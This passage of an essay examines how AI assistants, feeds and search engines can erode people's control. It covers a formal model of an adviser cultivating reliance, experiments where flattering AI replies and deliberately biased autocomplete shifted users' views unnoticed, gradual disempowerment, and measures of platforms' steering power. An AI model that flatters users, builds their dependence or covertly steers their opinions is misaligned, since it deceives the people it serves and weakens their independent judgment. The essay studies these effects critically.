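Oberman works this out for α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and no fading. Starting from zero reliance, the adviser gains from the investment only if γ is above c/(αη+c), or about 0.909. A less patient adviser, with γ below this threshold, always gives straight answers.

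At γ = 0.95, later rounds have a total weight of 19, so the first reliance-building message loses the adviser 0.1 now and gains it 0.19 later. The gain shrinks as independence falls, and it no longer exceeds the loss once reliance reaches about 0.47, which takes 64 rounds from zero. The adviser's best policy is then to give straight answers, but reliance doesn't fade, so the person with the hard task can still guarantee only about 0.53 a round. With γ = 0.99, the same formulas give a stopping point of about 0.90, after 229 rounds.

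The length of the relationship matters as much as patience. If reliance returns to zero at the end of each session, a message sent in the first round can benefit the adviser only during that session. In a session of 15 rounds, the adviser gains about 0.097 from the message, slightly less than it loses by sending it. In a session of 16 rounds, it gains about 0.102, slightly more than it loses. Building reliance is therefore a net loss in sessions of 15 rounds or fewer, even though the reward is the same. The company that owns a real assistant decides how long its memory lasts and what its training rewards, so the company would hold the relevant power even if nobody there had planned for users to become dependent.

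These figures depend on the assumption that reliance never fades. If a tenth of it faded each round, the same formulas imply that building reliance would not be worthwhile for the adviser, however patient it was.

It may be too generous to assistants to assume that they lose some approval when their messages build reliance. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, those who received flattering replies about a conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also rated these replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. If flattery builds reliance and pleases people immediately, c is negative, and flattery benefits even an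 adviser that gives no weight to the future.

Cheng and colleagues measured trust and intentions, but not how often people followed the AI's advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longer experiment, which found a modest shift in where people wanted to turn for advice. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of several AI systems or used none. The gap between people's wish to consult AI and their wish to consult friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, for those with a flattering AI than for those with a neutral one. The main reason seems to be that people with the flattering AI felt understood, since they had not become more certain of their views.

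### What the model leaves out

Oberman calls the single number for reliance a caricature. Ruth may follow her assistant's directions without thinking but ignore everything it says about her sister. She may also use advice without obeying it. If the assistant recommends an odd turn, she might infer traffic ahead and take a third route. The model can't represent this, so it can overstate how much control someone who reads advice critically has lost.

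The model also assumes that her wants stay fixed. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) had earlier argued in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that much of the danger is that an AI built to serve people's intentions can also change them. In their simulations, simple artificial agents ended up with very different values even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. An AI can reduce people's control this way without seeking power. But both the simulated agents and Oberman's driver are much simpler than real people.

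Oberman chose the values of α, c and η to illustrate the theorems and didn't estimate them from any product, so the 64 rounds and the 15-round limit are not predictions about a chatbot. The theorems do show that an adviser can be harmful over a thousand messages even if each message is harmless by itself.

### Lost skills and sensible deference

The driver who can't reconstruct her route has lost her independence, since she follows every instruction the assistant gives, and also a skill, since she couldn't find her way without it. Losing a skill through disuse is called deskilling. Independence and skill are often lost together, but a person can lack one and have the other. A retired taxi driver might obey every instruction and still know all the streets, while someone who never learned them may distrust the assistant and get lost. Oberman leaves deskilling out and notes that it could do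 harm even if no adviser had any reason to encourage it.

The best-known evidence of deskilling in practice concerns colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which experienced doctors worked with and without AI assistance. After AI had become routine, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. The doctors had no AI advice to follow in those examinations, so if AI caused the drop, it did so by dulling their skill or attention. But the study was observational, and other things may have changed at the same time. An earlier randomised trial had found that this kind of AI didn't improve detection.

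In one of the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had 585 Americans solve fraction problems and randomly gave some of them a sidebar AI that already had the answers. After 11 problems, the AI disappeared without warning. On the last three, people who had started with the AI solved 71 percent, compared with 77 percent in the control group. Most of the difference came from those who said they had mainly asked for answers, who solved 65 percent. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent.

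People chose how to use the AI, so the comparison between answers and hints doesn't prove that taking answers caused the drop. They are also unlikely to have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour. More likely, they had missed some practice or lost the will to try, especially as nobody paid them for correct answers. Whether such effects build up over years is unknown. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) show mathematically how AI could push reasoning and knowledge past a point where they no longer settle at a stable level, but they describe irreversible decline as a hypothesis.

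Studies of reliance can't settle whether relying on an adviser leads to a loss of control. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that even studies that follow people over time mostly examine whether people trust the AI when they should, not whether they can still reason well without it.

Following advice can also be the sensible thing to do. If a system is right more often than Ruth on some question, she will usually do worse by trusting herself. Some philosophers conclude that people should let a reliable authority's verdict replace their own reasons entirely. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks this goes too far for AI, whose reasoning is often hidden and whose mistakes may come without any sign of hesitation. He would have people treat its verdict as one weighty reason among others. They should follow it by default,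 but hold back in four cases:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable source disagrees.
- The person knows something relevant that the system has probably not considered.

Someone who follows these rules might take an assistant's advice 95 times out of 100 and still have an ε far below 0.95, because ε in Oberman's model is the chance that she does what a message directs, whatever it directs. An observer who only counted agreements would call her heavily reliant, but her response to bad advice would distinguish her from someone who has stopped thinking. *Who's in Charge?* likewise distinguishes deference from situational disempowerment, in which people hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own or act in ways that don't fit their values.

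Whether reliance becomes a loss of control also depends on consent and purpose. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and where they play. The coach has a great deal of power over the players, but uses it with their consent to improve their skills and careers. It would be odd to say that this disempowers them. A good coach also leaves players better able to play without one, and Liu and colleagues want AI to do the same for its users.

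### A whole society that relies

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss of control for society as a whole. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. That need gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. A government that depends on its citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers can't ignore them completely. About 60 percent of American national income goes to labour, and workers spend much of it on things they want.

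If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, that second kind of influence would disappear. Companies that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose business to those that didn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. People also couldn't easily use one system to repair another, because companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.

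Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet their basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what the economy produces or how the culture develops. Their prosperity may hide this change. Bales calls the loss of influence over civilisation "disenfranchisement" and distinguishes it from losing the ability to build a good life. Relative disempowerment is disenfranchisement of people who live comfortably, much like what Tocqueville feared.

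Losing control by relying on an adviser need not be domination. Like Weber's iron cage, which nobody owned, it can happen without anyone wanting it or being able to control it, so there may be no dominator in Pettit's sense.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, argues that some people would still hold control. Even if wages vanished, people who own capital would still receive its income, and AI could invest it for them. Their purchases would determine what AI systems produced. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reason to stop a process that was about to disempower them, and they would be few enough to coordinate. A small group is therefore more likely to gain extreme power. As an explicit guess, the notes put the chance that everyone loses control, even though AI systems reliably do what people want,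 at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want.

This reply is persuasive about the owners, but it gives everyone else little reason for reassurance. If it is right, most people would depend on the goodwill of a few, which makes the society-wide version look more like the argument about platforms.

One objection in the same notes is that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is competent and on people's side. That may be true of the results. But people in such a society would be like the person who has a kind adviser, does well every round, and couldn't resist if the advice changed. Whether they have lost anything depends on whether the AI's power over them matters even if it is never used.

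A slow process also leaves time to respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the opposition that new technologies have usually provoked. Workers and voters may organise long before their influence is gone, if they can tell that they are losing it.

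## Whether people notice

People can resist losing influence only if they can tell it is happening, and the fifth premise of the argument about platforms is that they mostly can't. The premise treats four things that Ruth might notice as one. She might notice that software selects what she sees, or that it has changed her mind, say about the bus lane. She might also notice that the app's owner could rearrange her feed without asking her, even if he never does, or that she can no longer manage without her assistant. Each kind of noticing needs its own evidence, because Ruth could know about the selection without knowing that it had turned her against the bus lane.

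### Knowing that software selects

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, nearly all of whom used the site every day. The researchers asked them whether a public post by a hypothetical friend called Sarah would turn up in their feeds. Twenty-five of the 40 didn't know that Facebook filtered their feeds. When they missed a post, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or not visiting often enough.

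The researchers then showed each person two columns, one with all their friends' recent posts and one with only the posts Facebook had put in their feed. Some people discovered posts by friends they had thought never posted. One had never seen anything from a certain friend and had "always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person". The hidden filter had given people false beliefs about their friends, a more concrete harm than not knowing how a website works.

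Fifteen of the forty people knew about the filter, and most had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, seven had reasoned that there was too much on Facebook to show, and some had done both. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew, apparently because Facebook shows managers how many people each post reaches. How long someone had used Facebook made no noticeable difference. The sample is too small to establish how common ignorance of the filter was in 2015, but the pattern suggests that people learn more about a feed from feedback on what it does than from looking at it.

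Awareness seems to have spread since then, at least by people's own account. In a Pew survey reported by Fortune (2018), 53 percent of American adults on Facebook said they didn't understand well why some posts appeared in their feeds and others didn't, and only 14 percent thought ordinary users had a lot of control. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reports in its *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* that 85 percent of the country's internet users say they know algorithms tailor what they see online, up from 81 percent in 2023.

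Such claims may be too generous. Digital Content Next, a trade association of publishers, points out that in Ofcom's newer figures 81 percent of people said they could recognise advertising, but only 52 percent correctly identified paid search results when tested. If Ruth's physiotherapist had paid for his place in her results, there is a fair chance she wouldn't have known.

The Lisbon Council's *Attitudes Towards Social Media Algorithms (2025)* reports on a survey of 3,351 people aged 12 to 17 in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain. Of these, 42 percent said they didn't notice algorithms shaping their feeds, and 68 percent wanted more control over the content. Since those shares add up to 110 percent, at least 10 percent must have said both. The two answers are compatible because a person can know that software picks the posts and still not notice it while scrolling.

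Adults want more say too. In a 2026 survey of 2,000 people for Cybersmile's *Forced Feed 2026*, many felt unaware of how algorithms decide what they see, and a majority wanted more insight and control. The fifth premise is mostly out of date as a claim about selection, though, because a typical adult now knows that software chooses the posts she sees. She is less likely to know which posts it left out, and she would need something like the two columns to find out.

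### Changes of mind that people miss

People seem to be much worse at noticing that a system has changed their opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. One of the researchers is Zalmanson, whose "illusion of mastery" was only a forecast.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes one of the experiments, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others used a word processor in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, kept suggesting phrases of about 24 words that they could accept by pressing the tab key. The researchers had set the model up to favour testing. Another group read a list of the model's arguments before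 writing without an assistant. Afterwards everyone answered questions about testing, mixed in with unrelated ones to hide the purpose of the study.

On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. Reading the list of arguments had a weaker effect, so information alone can't explain the assistant's effect. About 30 percent of those with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their views shifted too. They chose to refuse its suggestions, so they may differ from the others in ways that skew the comparison. But if they refused because they disagreed with the assistant, as seems likely, the comparison probably understates how far it moved them.

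In the other experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task to see how far each person's views shifted. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, gave conservative suggestions on some topics and liberal ones on others. The views of people who wrote with it again shifted towards the positions it suggested, and the control group's views did not shift.

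Few of them noticed. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most people also disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither group's views shifted any less. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to each biased suggestion, which the team has not yet tested.

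The evidence that people failed to notice the bias in the suggestions is stronger than the evidence that they failed to notice being influenced. The suggestions were deliberately one-sided, so participants who called them balanced were wrong. But some of those who denied being influenced may have been right, because an average shift of half a point could mean that half the participants moved by a whole point and the rest didn't move at all.

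It is also unknown whether the shift lasts for weeks or fades by the next day. The researchers chose the bias themselves, so their results show what the owner of a writing assistant could do with it, not what any company is doing.

An earlier experiment by Naaman and others suggests that people most easily overlook bias in their own favour. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, about two-thirds of them with an assistant that favoured one side. Only 10 percent of those who already agreed with that side noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed. Yet those who disagreed were less likely to think it had influenced them (about 20 percent, compared with 34 percent of those who agreed). These figures are approximate because the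 researchers asked for people's original opinions only at the end, when the assistant had already influenced some of the answers.

Flattery may work because people don't notice it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering AI replies made people surer that they were right in a conflict. 1,605 participants read a reply to someone else's dilemma and imagined that it was their own, and another 800 discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do*, 2026). According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), people called the flattering and unflattering versions objective at the same rate. Some described the flattering one as "fair" or "free from bias".

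In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified, whatever the user had done, so neither was objective. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who had talked to the critical one. Some of this gap may have come from criticism lowering the second group's ratings, and there was no neutral version for comparison. People also preferred the flattering replies, which is a reason to be cautious about evidence from user ratings, including users' ratings of their conversations with Claude.

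Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says that users know models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. The models' tone may help to hide it, since they rarely told people outright that they were right. One user, who had pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years, asked whether this was wrong. The model attributed the behaviour to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

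Expertise doesn't reliably help people notice what influences them. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed both groups about equally. The students admitted this, while most of the agents insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

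In a 1997 experiment that Requarth also recounts, B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised them. They repeatedly told some players that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played. Compared with players who received generic feedback, these players still felt better about themselves and thought the computer was more competent.

Requarth argues that recognizing a bad suggestion and noticing a change in one's own sense of the problem are separate abilities. A neuroscientist can reject every comment an AI makes on her grant proposal and still end up worrying about different weaknesses in it than she did before. This is consistent with the finding that some people's views shifted even though they accepted none of the assistant's words. But Requarth acknowledges that nobody has yet followed scientists over time to see whether this happens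 to them, and scientists may be better than most people at resisting it.

### Finding out who is in charge

Introspection can't detect a power that its holder hasn't used, since that power may not yet have affected the person. People learn about such power as tenants learn who owns their building, by reading, asking or meeting the landlord. Pettit accepts that people can be dominated without knowing it, though he says a dominator has to know.

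Many people suspect that they have little say. In the survey of European teenagers, 56 percent worried that platforms control their experience. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* finds that most Americans think they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. The Next Web (2026) reports that 59 percent have little or no confidence that American companies will develop AI responsibly. But these are general attitudes, and someone can distrust technology companies without realising that one of them could suddenly remove the tool she works with.

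In August 2025, OpenAI made its new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and took away most users' access to an older one, GPT-4o. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts on X from nine days that month. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and called this a basic right. Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches a child's plate away. OpenAI had removed an option these users had chosen, which looks like interference in Pettit's sense, although the company presented the change as progress.

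Lai also counted how often people complained about their rights, their consent or their lack of a voice. Such complaints appeared in about 15 percent of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. They appeared in 52 percent of posts with words like "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 such posts, so Lai considers the result suggestive. Grief and betrayal showed no similar pattern.

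The protesters clearly noticed OpenAI's power once the company had used it. What they knew before is less clear, since all the posts date from after the announcement. Some may have known that OpenAI could withdraw the model and only misjudged whether it would.

OpenAI made GPT-4o available again within days, as an option alongside the new model, so its power wasn't wholly unchecked. The hashtag gave users open knowledge that others wanted the same thing, which the neighbours in Lovett and Pettit's park lacked. But users had won a concession rather than a right, because OpenAI was still free to withdraw the model again. One user promised, "I forgive you if you keep 4o forever", which is roughly how the republican writers expected dependent people to talk.

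### Noticing dependence

The protest also showed people's dependence on GPT-4o. About 13 percent of the posts described relying on it for work or other tasks, and about 27 percent described an attachment to it. One user called its sudden loss a huge blow to a creative business. Another, who had named the assistant Rui, wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Relatively few posts mentioned moving to a competitor. Lai suggests that many users thought their companion was inseparable from that one model, so they didn't believe they could move it elsewhere. Exported memories might be enough for Ruth, but they wouldn't have helped the person who had lost Rui.

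These posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings for an audience. Distress is also an unreliable sign of dependence. Some people who cried over GPT-4o may have been managing well a month later, and others who didn't mind may since have found that they can't write a cover letter without help.

Overuse is easier to notice than dependence. In a survey of 7,533 British adults for Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), 67 percent of those online said they sometimes spend too long on their devices, and 40 percent said this happens most days. Among the European teenagers, 57 percent said that algorithms keep them online longer than they intended. But a person can waste three hours a day on an app she could easily give up, and still be lost without a navigation app she uses for ten minutes a day. Dependence is harder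 to notice because a driver discovers that she has forgotten the route only when she tries to drive it without the app.

People may also misjudge how well they do with AI help. In a study that Requarth describes, participants used ChatGPT to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately. People who can't tell how well they are doing with an assistant will probably also struggle to guess how they would do alone.

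### Workarounds and false alarms

A good deal of evidence suggests that many users suspect platforms are influencing them. Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* reports that 88 percent of users have tried to train their feeds, for example by changing what they engage with or searching for things they want to see more of. Some people Ofcom interviewed set time limits on their devices, delete apps or leave their phones at home.

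Eslami and colleagues saw participants move from resentment to this kind of management. Many were angry when they first saw the hidden posts, and nine thought Facebook should not choose for them. But more than half came to appreciate the filter once they saw what it had left out, such as birthday messages between friends that had nothing to do with them. When participants could re-sort a sample of posts, they changed only 17 percent on average. They were less happy with how Facebook had sorted their friends, and moved 43 percent of them to another category.

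Thirty participants answered a follow-up email two to six months later. Twenty-one had started to influence what they saw, for example by sorting posts by date or liking posts more carefully. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with their feeds as before, and six were less satisfied. One had stopped using Facebook because they felt lied to when it didn't tell them about the filter.

Most of these people stayed content after they found out, which counts against the view that users are content only because they don't know. They also felt more in control, and the survey in Decision Marketing found that people who feel more in control of their feeds are more satisfied with social media. But they may not have as much control as they feel they do. A user who trains her feed gives the software different signals, but the owner decides what those signals do. One of Eslami's participants felt less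 able to get what she wanted from the feed after the study, because "the rules can change at any time".

People also see influence where there is none, or attribute it to the wrong source. Some of Eslami's participants noticed that they weren't seeing friends' posts and wrongly concluded that the friends were hiding them. In earlier research that Eslami and colleagues cite, some users blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, when the pictures filled their feeds because other users liked them. Some teenagers put brand names in their posts because they believed that Facebook ranked commercial words higher, and they had no good way to check. An X user who blamed the feed algorithm for her loyalty to a political party would probably be mistaken too, since switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on party identification.

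Whether people feel manipulated is weak evidence of whether they are. The 2023 writing experiment can't show how often people wrongly suspect bias, because the researchers asked about bias only among participants who had a biased assistant. To find out, researchers would also have to ask people who had used a balanced one.

### How critics could know

If nobody can notice these influences, it seems that critics can't know about them either, since they also use feeds and assistants. A critic who claims to see what a billion users have missed needs to explain how she escaped those influences.

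The objection works well against critics who rely on their own impressions. Marcuse thought people had to become aware of their servitude, but he couldn't point to a method by which he had detected it. A columnist who is sure that phones have taken over her readers' minds has the same problem. But the premise is only that people can't notice an influence *from the inside*. Researchers can still detect it if they can compare people who received it with people who did not.

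Suppose 500 people write with a biased assistant and then average 3.4 on a five-point scale, while 500 who write alone average 3.0. If the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, and the gap is too large to be luck, the assistant caused most or all of it. The researchers would then know that the assistant had swayed some people, even if all 500 who used it sincerely denied having changed. They couldn't say which individuals it had swayed, and they might be just as easy to sway themselves.

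Measuring people's judgments before exposure can also help reveal an AI's influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants first judged on their own whether each of 150 sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. Then, after each new judgment, they saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They did so about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. Their own judgments became more biased than they had been at the start. Without the first 150 answers, both participants and researchers might have thought the participants had that bias all along. Naaman does something similar by writing down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

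Interruptions are a better way to find dependence. When Liu and colleagues removed an AI without warning, people solved fewer fraction problems than those who had never had it. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o was a cruder version of the same test. But an interruption has to last, because almost anyone does worse on the first day without a familiar tool, and a week of irritability after losing one doesn't prove that a person can no longer cope.

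Records can show what people overlooked or forgot. People who saw the columns of shown and hidden posts corrected their beliefs about their friends within minutes. In the 2023 writing experiment, keystroke logs showed that people wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the model. This rules out the simple explanation that people let the model write the essay and then agreed with it. But platforms hold most of the records that matter. Eslami and colleagues obtained the hidden posts through an interface that Facebook offered to outside software, and a company can close such an interface.

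These methods can also show that a critic is wrong, which matters because Polsby objected that no evidence could count against claims about hidden interests. Guess and colleagues tested whether Facebook's feed algorithm affected political attitudes and found no significant effect. A critic who replies that the real effect must be too deep to measure makes the claim untestable again.

The objection still has some force for slow changes that reach everyone. Nearly all adults in rich countries have used search engines for two decades, so researchers have few similar people to compare them with. If search has gradually changed what people think is worth asking, researchers may never be able to show this as confidently as they can show the effects of an assistant that one group used for one essay. Critics should make claims about such widespread changes more tentatively than they usually do.

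### Unnoticed influence and lost control

The writing experiments don't show that people who miss an influence have lost control of their opinions. People often miss influences. The estate agents didn't realise that the listed price had swayed them, but they were still valuing the houses, and a colleague could have argued them out of a figure. The essay writers moved by half a point, on average, on a single question after one short task, and something they read the next day could have moved them back.

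Noticing an influence doesn't guarantee control over it either. The participants who received a warning knew about the bias and shifted just as far. Hussain, the London courier, says that the gig companies control him, but he can do little about it. Awareness helps people when they have some way to act on it, such as a setting that works, a rival service, or enough other users to complain with them.

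Suppose Ruth's feed has made her a little more hostile to the bus lane without her noticing. If a neighbour who cycles to work tells her how much safer the road has become, she may well change her mind again, even without knowing where her first opinion came from. The unnoticed influence is a bigger problem if it is large, keeps pushing the same way for years, or also affects the sources she would use to check it. For example, if she asks her assistant whether the lane is a good idea, and it has learned to agree with her because she likes being told she is right, she will probably come away more certain and believe she has had a second opinion.

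## Measuring steering power and lost control

Comparing randomly chosen groups can show that a feed or an assistant has changed people's minds, but not how much more the firm that owns it could do, or whether the people affected have lost anything that matters to them. Computer scientists have proposed separate measures for the firm's power and for what happens to its users, and a firm can score high on one and low on the other.

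### How far a firm could move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure a firm's power by how much it could change people's behaviour if it changed its algorithm. A prediction is performative when it helps to bring about what it predicts. For example, a video site may predict that a clip will be popular, put it at the top of the page for that reason, and so make it popular. Their definition is

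P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the group of users and F is the set of changes the firm could make to its algorithm. z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the firm made change f, and dist is the distance between the two. E averages over chance. An investigator finds P by working out how far each possible change would move users on average and taking the largest result.

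Suppose 1,000 people use a search engine to find a physiotherapist. The distance is 0 if a person would book the same clinic as now and 1 if they would book a different one. Of all the ways the company could re-rank the clinics, the one with the largest effect would make 120 people book a different clinic. The company's performative power is then 120/1,000, or 0.12. It is 0.12 even if the company never changes the ranking, so the measure covers unused power, as Pettit's definition of domination does.

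The score depends heavily on what the investigator decides to count. Hardt and colleagues discuss a video platform whose power over viewers might be measured by the change in hours they spend watching radical videos, and its power over video makers by the change in what they make. The score also depends on which changes by the company the investigator considers. A search company could delete every clinic but one from its results, which would move far more than 120 bookings, so a score means little unless the investigator says which changes it covers.

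Regulators may still find performative power easier to work with than the usual measures of market power, which are based on prices and market shares. Feeds and search engines are free to use, and it is hard to say where their market ends. Regulators can measure performative power without defining the market. Even if they overlooked a competitor, it would still lower the score by giving users somewhere else to go.

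Performative power also affects a company's incentives. A video site can make money by predicting what viewers will watch, or by making them easier to predict, for example by getting them used to one kind of video. Hardt and colleagues prove that, compared with just learning from past data, steering users can reduce a firm's prediction errors by at most a fixed multiple of its performative power. A firm with very little of this power therefore has little to gain from changing its users, while a firm with a lot of it may gain more, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

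### Why a perfect substitute can bring it to zero

Hardt and colleagues use a simple model to show how competition limits a firm's power. In an invented version of the model, a video site promotes only videos above a certain length, so creators pad their videos to qualify. If the site has no competitors, it can raise the minimum length until the promotion is only just worth the effort of padding.

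Now suppose a second site offers the same thing, and creators go wherever the minimum is lower. The sites undercut each other until neither can lower its minimum further without losing money. If one of them then raised its minimum, its creators would move to the other site and go on making the same videos. No change open to either site would alter what anyone produces, so each site's performative power is zero.

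Few real platforms are as interchangeable as the two sites in the model. Someone whose friends are all on one social network can't simply replace it with a rival, even if the software is identical. The two sites also have to act separately, because colluding firms could together have as much power as a monopolist. Radical republicans worry about this kind of dependence on a whole group of owners.

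Even a monopolist's power has a ceiling in the model:

P ≤ 2L × (value of the service − value of the next best option)

L is the most that people's behaviour can change for each unit of loss to themselves. The difference in brackets is what a person would lose by leaving, which is roughly what economists tried to measure when they asked students how much they would have to be paid to quit TikTok. L helps explain how a company can steer people who could easily leave. If people lose almost nothing by changing their behaviour, L is very large, so even a service only slightly better than its rivals can have a lot of power. For example, Ruth loses nothing by clicking on the first search result instead of the second.

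Personalisation increases power as well. A single minimum length will be too high for some creators to bother with and easy for others to meet. A site that could set a separate minimum for each creator could push each as far as they were willing to go.

### Swapping search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for using its search engine to favour its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down the results, often by several places, and displayed its own in eye-catching boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The case raised the question of how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging its results page.

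Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured steering power without Google's help. They built a browser extension that hid each page of search results for about 40 milliseconds, picked an arrangement at random and revealed the page. It could leave the results unchanged, swap two of them, or hide the advertisements and shopping boxes. The extension recorded which position people clicked, but not what they searched for. Eighty-five people used it between September 2023 and January 2024, and the researchers analysed 45,625 of their clicks, nearly all on Google.

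Google's top-ranked result received 43 percent of clicks in its usual place. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24 percent. When the extension swapped it with the third, its share fell by 27 percentage points from the original 43 percent. Google's performative power over clicks on that result was therefore at least 0.27 among these users.

This is only a lower bound because comparing averages can hide some of the change. If a re-ranking led 70 of the 1,000 people in the earlier example to choose a clinic and 50 others to abandon it, the clinic would gain 20 bookings. An experiment would measure an effect of 0.02, but the true figure would be 0.12 because 120 people changed their choice. The researchers also kept their changes small. An earlier experiment on Bing, which figured in the Commission's case, had to stop after a week because the rearranged results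 were so much worse.

The first result on the page got the most clicks whichever result it was, but Google's own first choice got more clicks in that position than the results that the extension promoted. People seem to respond to both position and relevance. In an initial test round, nothing in participants' feedback suggested that they had noticed the rearrangements.

Moving a result down and adding advertisements and shopping boxes to the page reduces its clicks more than either change alone. On searches that normally brought up a shopping box, the combination cut the top result's clicks by 66 percent, even though it moved down only one place. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use this figure to estimate how many of a business's visitors Google could redirect. If 80 percent of a site's visitors come from Google, and 70 percent of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, Google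 could redirect about 30 percent of the site's visitors (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). The second 0.8 is an assumed reduction in the average effect, because the second result has fewer clicks to lose than the first.

If Ruth's physiotherapist depended on Google to that extent, he could lose nearly a third of his website's visitors and never find out why. Ruth might lose very little, since the clinic that replaced him could be just as good. The experiment is better evidence of power over the businesses in the results than over the people searching, because we can learn little from their clicks about what they come to believe or want.

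The participants were also a convenience sample of people the researchers trusted and had contacted personally or by email. Only about 600 searches were on Bing, where the effect looked larger but was much less certain. Carovano works for Italy's competition authority, but the paper doesn't represent its views.

### Small scores and newer uses

Investigators can sometimes estimate performative power from existing data. Hardt and colleagues used an earlier study of search advertising, which found that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per appearance. The search company's power over those clicks is therefore at least 0.0048. Because people rarely click on advertisements, this small increase gave the advertiser about 21 percent more clicks.

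The experiment with X's feed algorithm yields a similar bound. Views of the Trump investigations shifted by 5.5 points, so X's power over that opinion was at least 0.055 among people who had previously avoided the algorithm. Extending either result to everyone requires assuming that what one person sees doesn't affect how another behaves. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, makes the same assumption when it derives such bounds. The assumption is more plausible for search than for a social network, where users pass things on to each other.

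Newer work is more theoretical. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) considers institutions that mislead people about their algorithms, so that people adapt to one model while a different one decides the outcome. For example, a video site might announce that it rewards long videos but secretly rank them by something else. Creators would make longer videos even though the ranking algorithm hadn't changed, so an investigator who looked only for changes to the algorithm would miss the site's influence.

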